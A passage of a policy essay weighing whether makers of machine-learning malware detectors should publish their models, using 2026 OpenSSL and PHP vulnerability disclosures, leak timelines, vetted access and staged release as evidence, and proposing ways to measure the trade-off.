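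Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) reports that the security company AISLE used an AI system to find all 12 flaws that OpenSSL fixed in a January release. Some dated from 1998. OpenSSL adopted AISLE's fixes for five of them, and AISLE found six other problems before the faulty code reached users. OpenSSL still had more flaws, and a release on 1 December fixed another 16, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

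About nine in ten reports did not become published vulnerabilities, but somebody still had to deal with them. @IT reports a similar experience at PHP, which published 15 vulnerabilities from July onwards while handling more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, says that AI-assisted reports are now mostly well made, but each takes hours or days to assess and few include a fix. Developers can usually repair a flaw quickly once they have confirmed it.

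Anderson predicted this burden in 2002. Testers with the source code find flaws faster, so a company that gives it to them must fix many more flaws before they find its product as reliable as less efficient testers would have. The company might reasonably keep its code closed to avoid the work.

Stenberg also receives duplicates because many people run the same tools. A hundred people who ask the same AI model the same question don't provide a hundred times as much testing as one person, so the *u* in the break-even formula should count only searches that check something earlier searches didn't.

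A detector might attract less outside help than OpenSSL, on which a large part of the internet depends. Reports of its flaws would also be harder to interpret, because someone with the weights could generate thousands of evasive files in a day that all exploit one weakness. The number of distinct weaknesses outsiders find would therefore be a better measure of the value of publication than the number of files they submit.

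### How fast can the defender repair?

PHP's developers took 71 days to release a fix after Calif's report, even though they made the problem their highest priority. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware. Its security team had considered several solutions since 2024 but feared the consequences of releasing a wrong one, as the foundation admits in a statement quoted in ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

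The plan was to release the fix on 22 October and keep the details secret until then. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a report by a company that filters web traffic, combines the foundation's account of what went wrong with its own records. All times are in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers circulate online, without technical details |
| 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
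| about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, publishes software containing it |
| 14:00 | Scheduled time of PHP's official release |

By the official release, such tools had used more than 100 internet addresses to contact sites that Fastly protects. Senders labeled about a third of their traffic over the first day and a half as defensive, so not all of it was hostile. Chainguard's early release let attackers study the repair before most users could install it, but the scanning had already begun by then. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). If so, delaying disclosure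 protects users less than it used to, and developers have to release repairs faster.

Users also have to install the repair. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) says that only an update solves the problem completely, and it offers minimal repairs even for three versions that PHP no longer supports. Yet Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports, citing data from the internet-scanning company Censys, that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched about four weeks later.

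Fixes can be easier to distribute for a detector than for PHP, because a company that runs its detector on its own servers can replace the model for every customer at once. But PHP's repair removed known faults in the code, whereas retraining may only teach a detector to recognise the reported files. PHP's experience applies more directly to a detector's extractor.

### Does one flaw reach many users?

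The PHP flaws existed on tens of millions of servers, but an exploit that worked on one server rarely worked unchanged on another. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) explains that the attack depends on how a server arranges its memory, which varies with the version of PHP and the software around it. Many computers also randomise this arrangement each time a program starts.

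This seems to have limited the damage. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, counted millions of attempts within a day or so of the release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). Confirmed break-ins were much rarer, though investigators may yet find more. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* notes that the security company Sophos withdrew its first report of one. But some attacks worked. Hacktron cites a finding by Dream Research that attackers took control of 24 firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on Check Point's security gateways, and some of those attacks involved destructive tools.

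A detector that is identical on every customer's computer lacks this protection, since a file that evades one copy should evade them all. Random memory layouts fit Kerckhoffs's principle well because the method can be public while each computer's layout stays secret. A detector's maker could similarly train a different model for each customer, but evasions often transfer between models trained on similar data. Variation may not protect PHP servers for long either. In Hacktron's tests, the most advanced AI models adapted the exploit to a new target within hours, although the open models it tried could not.

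### Publishing only part of a detector

A company could publish the extractor's code and keep the weights private. Outsiders could then look for files that the extractor misreads, and engineers can fix those errors much as PHP's engineers fixed theirs. But attackers would learn which features to use in a surrogate. A company could also give researchers a complete detector to attack that isn't the one it sells, as Endgame did with its EMBER release.

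Another choice is to give the weights only to vetted researchers. This adds testing without helping attackers, provided nobody leaks the weights. In the earlier example, with λ = 4 and 10,000 hours of staff testing, the outcomes are as follows:

| Choice | Attackers' search time |
|---|---|
| Weights secret, no outside testing | 40,000 hours |
| Vetted researchers add 10,000 hours | 80,000 hours |
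| Vetted researchers add 10,000 hours, then the weights leak | 20,000 hours |
| Weights public, outsiders add 10,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Weights public, outsiders add 100,000 hours | 110,000 hours |

Only a large public effort gives the best result, which counts against vetted access even though it looks attractive here. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of researchers given access. If each of 50 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The PHP case shows how details can leak by accident or through impatience, although most of them stayed secret for ten weeks. Leaked weights also remain useful to attackers until the maker substantially changes the detector, whereas a leaked patch becomes less useful to them as users install it.

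The maker could instead delay publication. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two language models whose makers did this. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and Grover's makers at first gave the largest model's weights only to researchers who asked by email, then published them several months later. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answer such arguments by pointing out that many potential attackers have less skill and computing power than the most capable ones.

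A detector's maker could publish each model after replacing it. In ordinary software, a delay gives engineers time to write a patch. With a detector, the delay has to last until attackers can no longer use the old model as a good surrogate for the current one, and retraining on mostly the same files may not make the two models different enough. The maker can check by building evasions against the old model and trying them on the new one. If most of them still work, it is too early to publish.

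Publishing only test results helps buyers compare products and reveals less to attackers than publishing the code. The results need to come from independent testers who had full access, because a maker can choose flattering tests. A detailed breakdown would show attackers which kinds of malware get through most often, so the testers could give it only to the maker and publish overall rates for each type of attacker. Fenaux and colleagues found that even disclosing that a model has a defence can help attackers slightly. Published results also don't bring in new testers, so they are a poor substitute for outside access if the maker's staff have missed something important.

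### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Anderson suggested comparing the reliability of programs that have split into an open and a closed version. PHP and OpenSSL can't be compared this way because both were always open. Cal.com now has an open and a closed version of its software, but the two versions differ too much for a clean test.

Researchers could measure λ for a detector directly by recruiting two equally skilled teams, giving one the weights and the other only what a customer gets, and paying both for working evasions. The ratio of the teams' average search times is λ. A third team with the code but not the weights would show how much of the advantage comes from the code and how much from the weights. Researchers would need to test several detectors, because λ could differ greatly between an installed antivirus product and a bank's private fraud monitor.

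Investigators could keep a dated archive of malicious files to learn whether attackers would have found an evasion anyway. When a researcher reported a new evasion, they could search the archive for earlier uses of it. If attackers had already used most reported evasions, they would learn little from publication. A sudden rise in use after each report would suggest that attackers were learning from the reports. The search would need to target the underlying trick, since different attackers might apply it in different ways.

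A detector's maker could also measure how publication benefits defenders. After publishing the detector, it could count the distinct weaknesses that outsiders reported and its staff had missed, and the hours spent on reports that led nowhere. For each weakness, it could record how many days passed before the reported evasion and automatically generated variations of it stopped working on 90% of customers' systems. A repair should count only if the false-positive rate stays the same.

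The most direct test would be an experiment with consenting customers. A company could train two detectors that perform equally well in private tests, randomly assign customers to them, and publish one detector's weights. Over the next year, it would count the successful attacks that got past each, using evidence that doesn't depend on the detectors, such as stolen money and later investigations. Attackers might use the published detector to find evasions that also beat the secret one, which would make publication look safer than it is. The company would therefore need a third group whose detector had little in common with the published one, and would have to compare each group's losses before and after publication.
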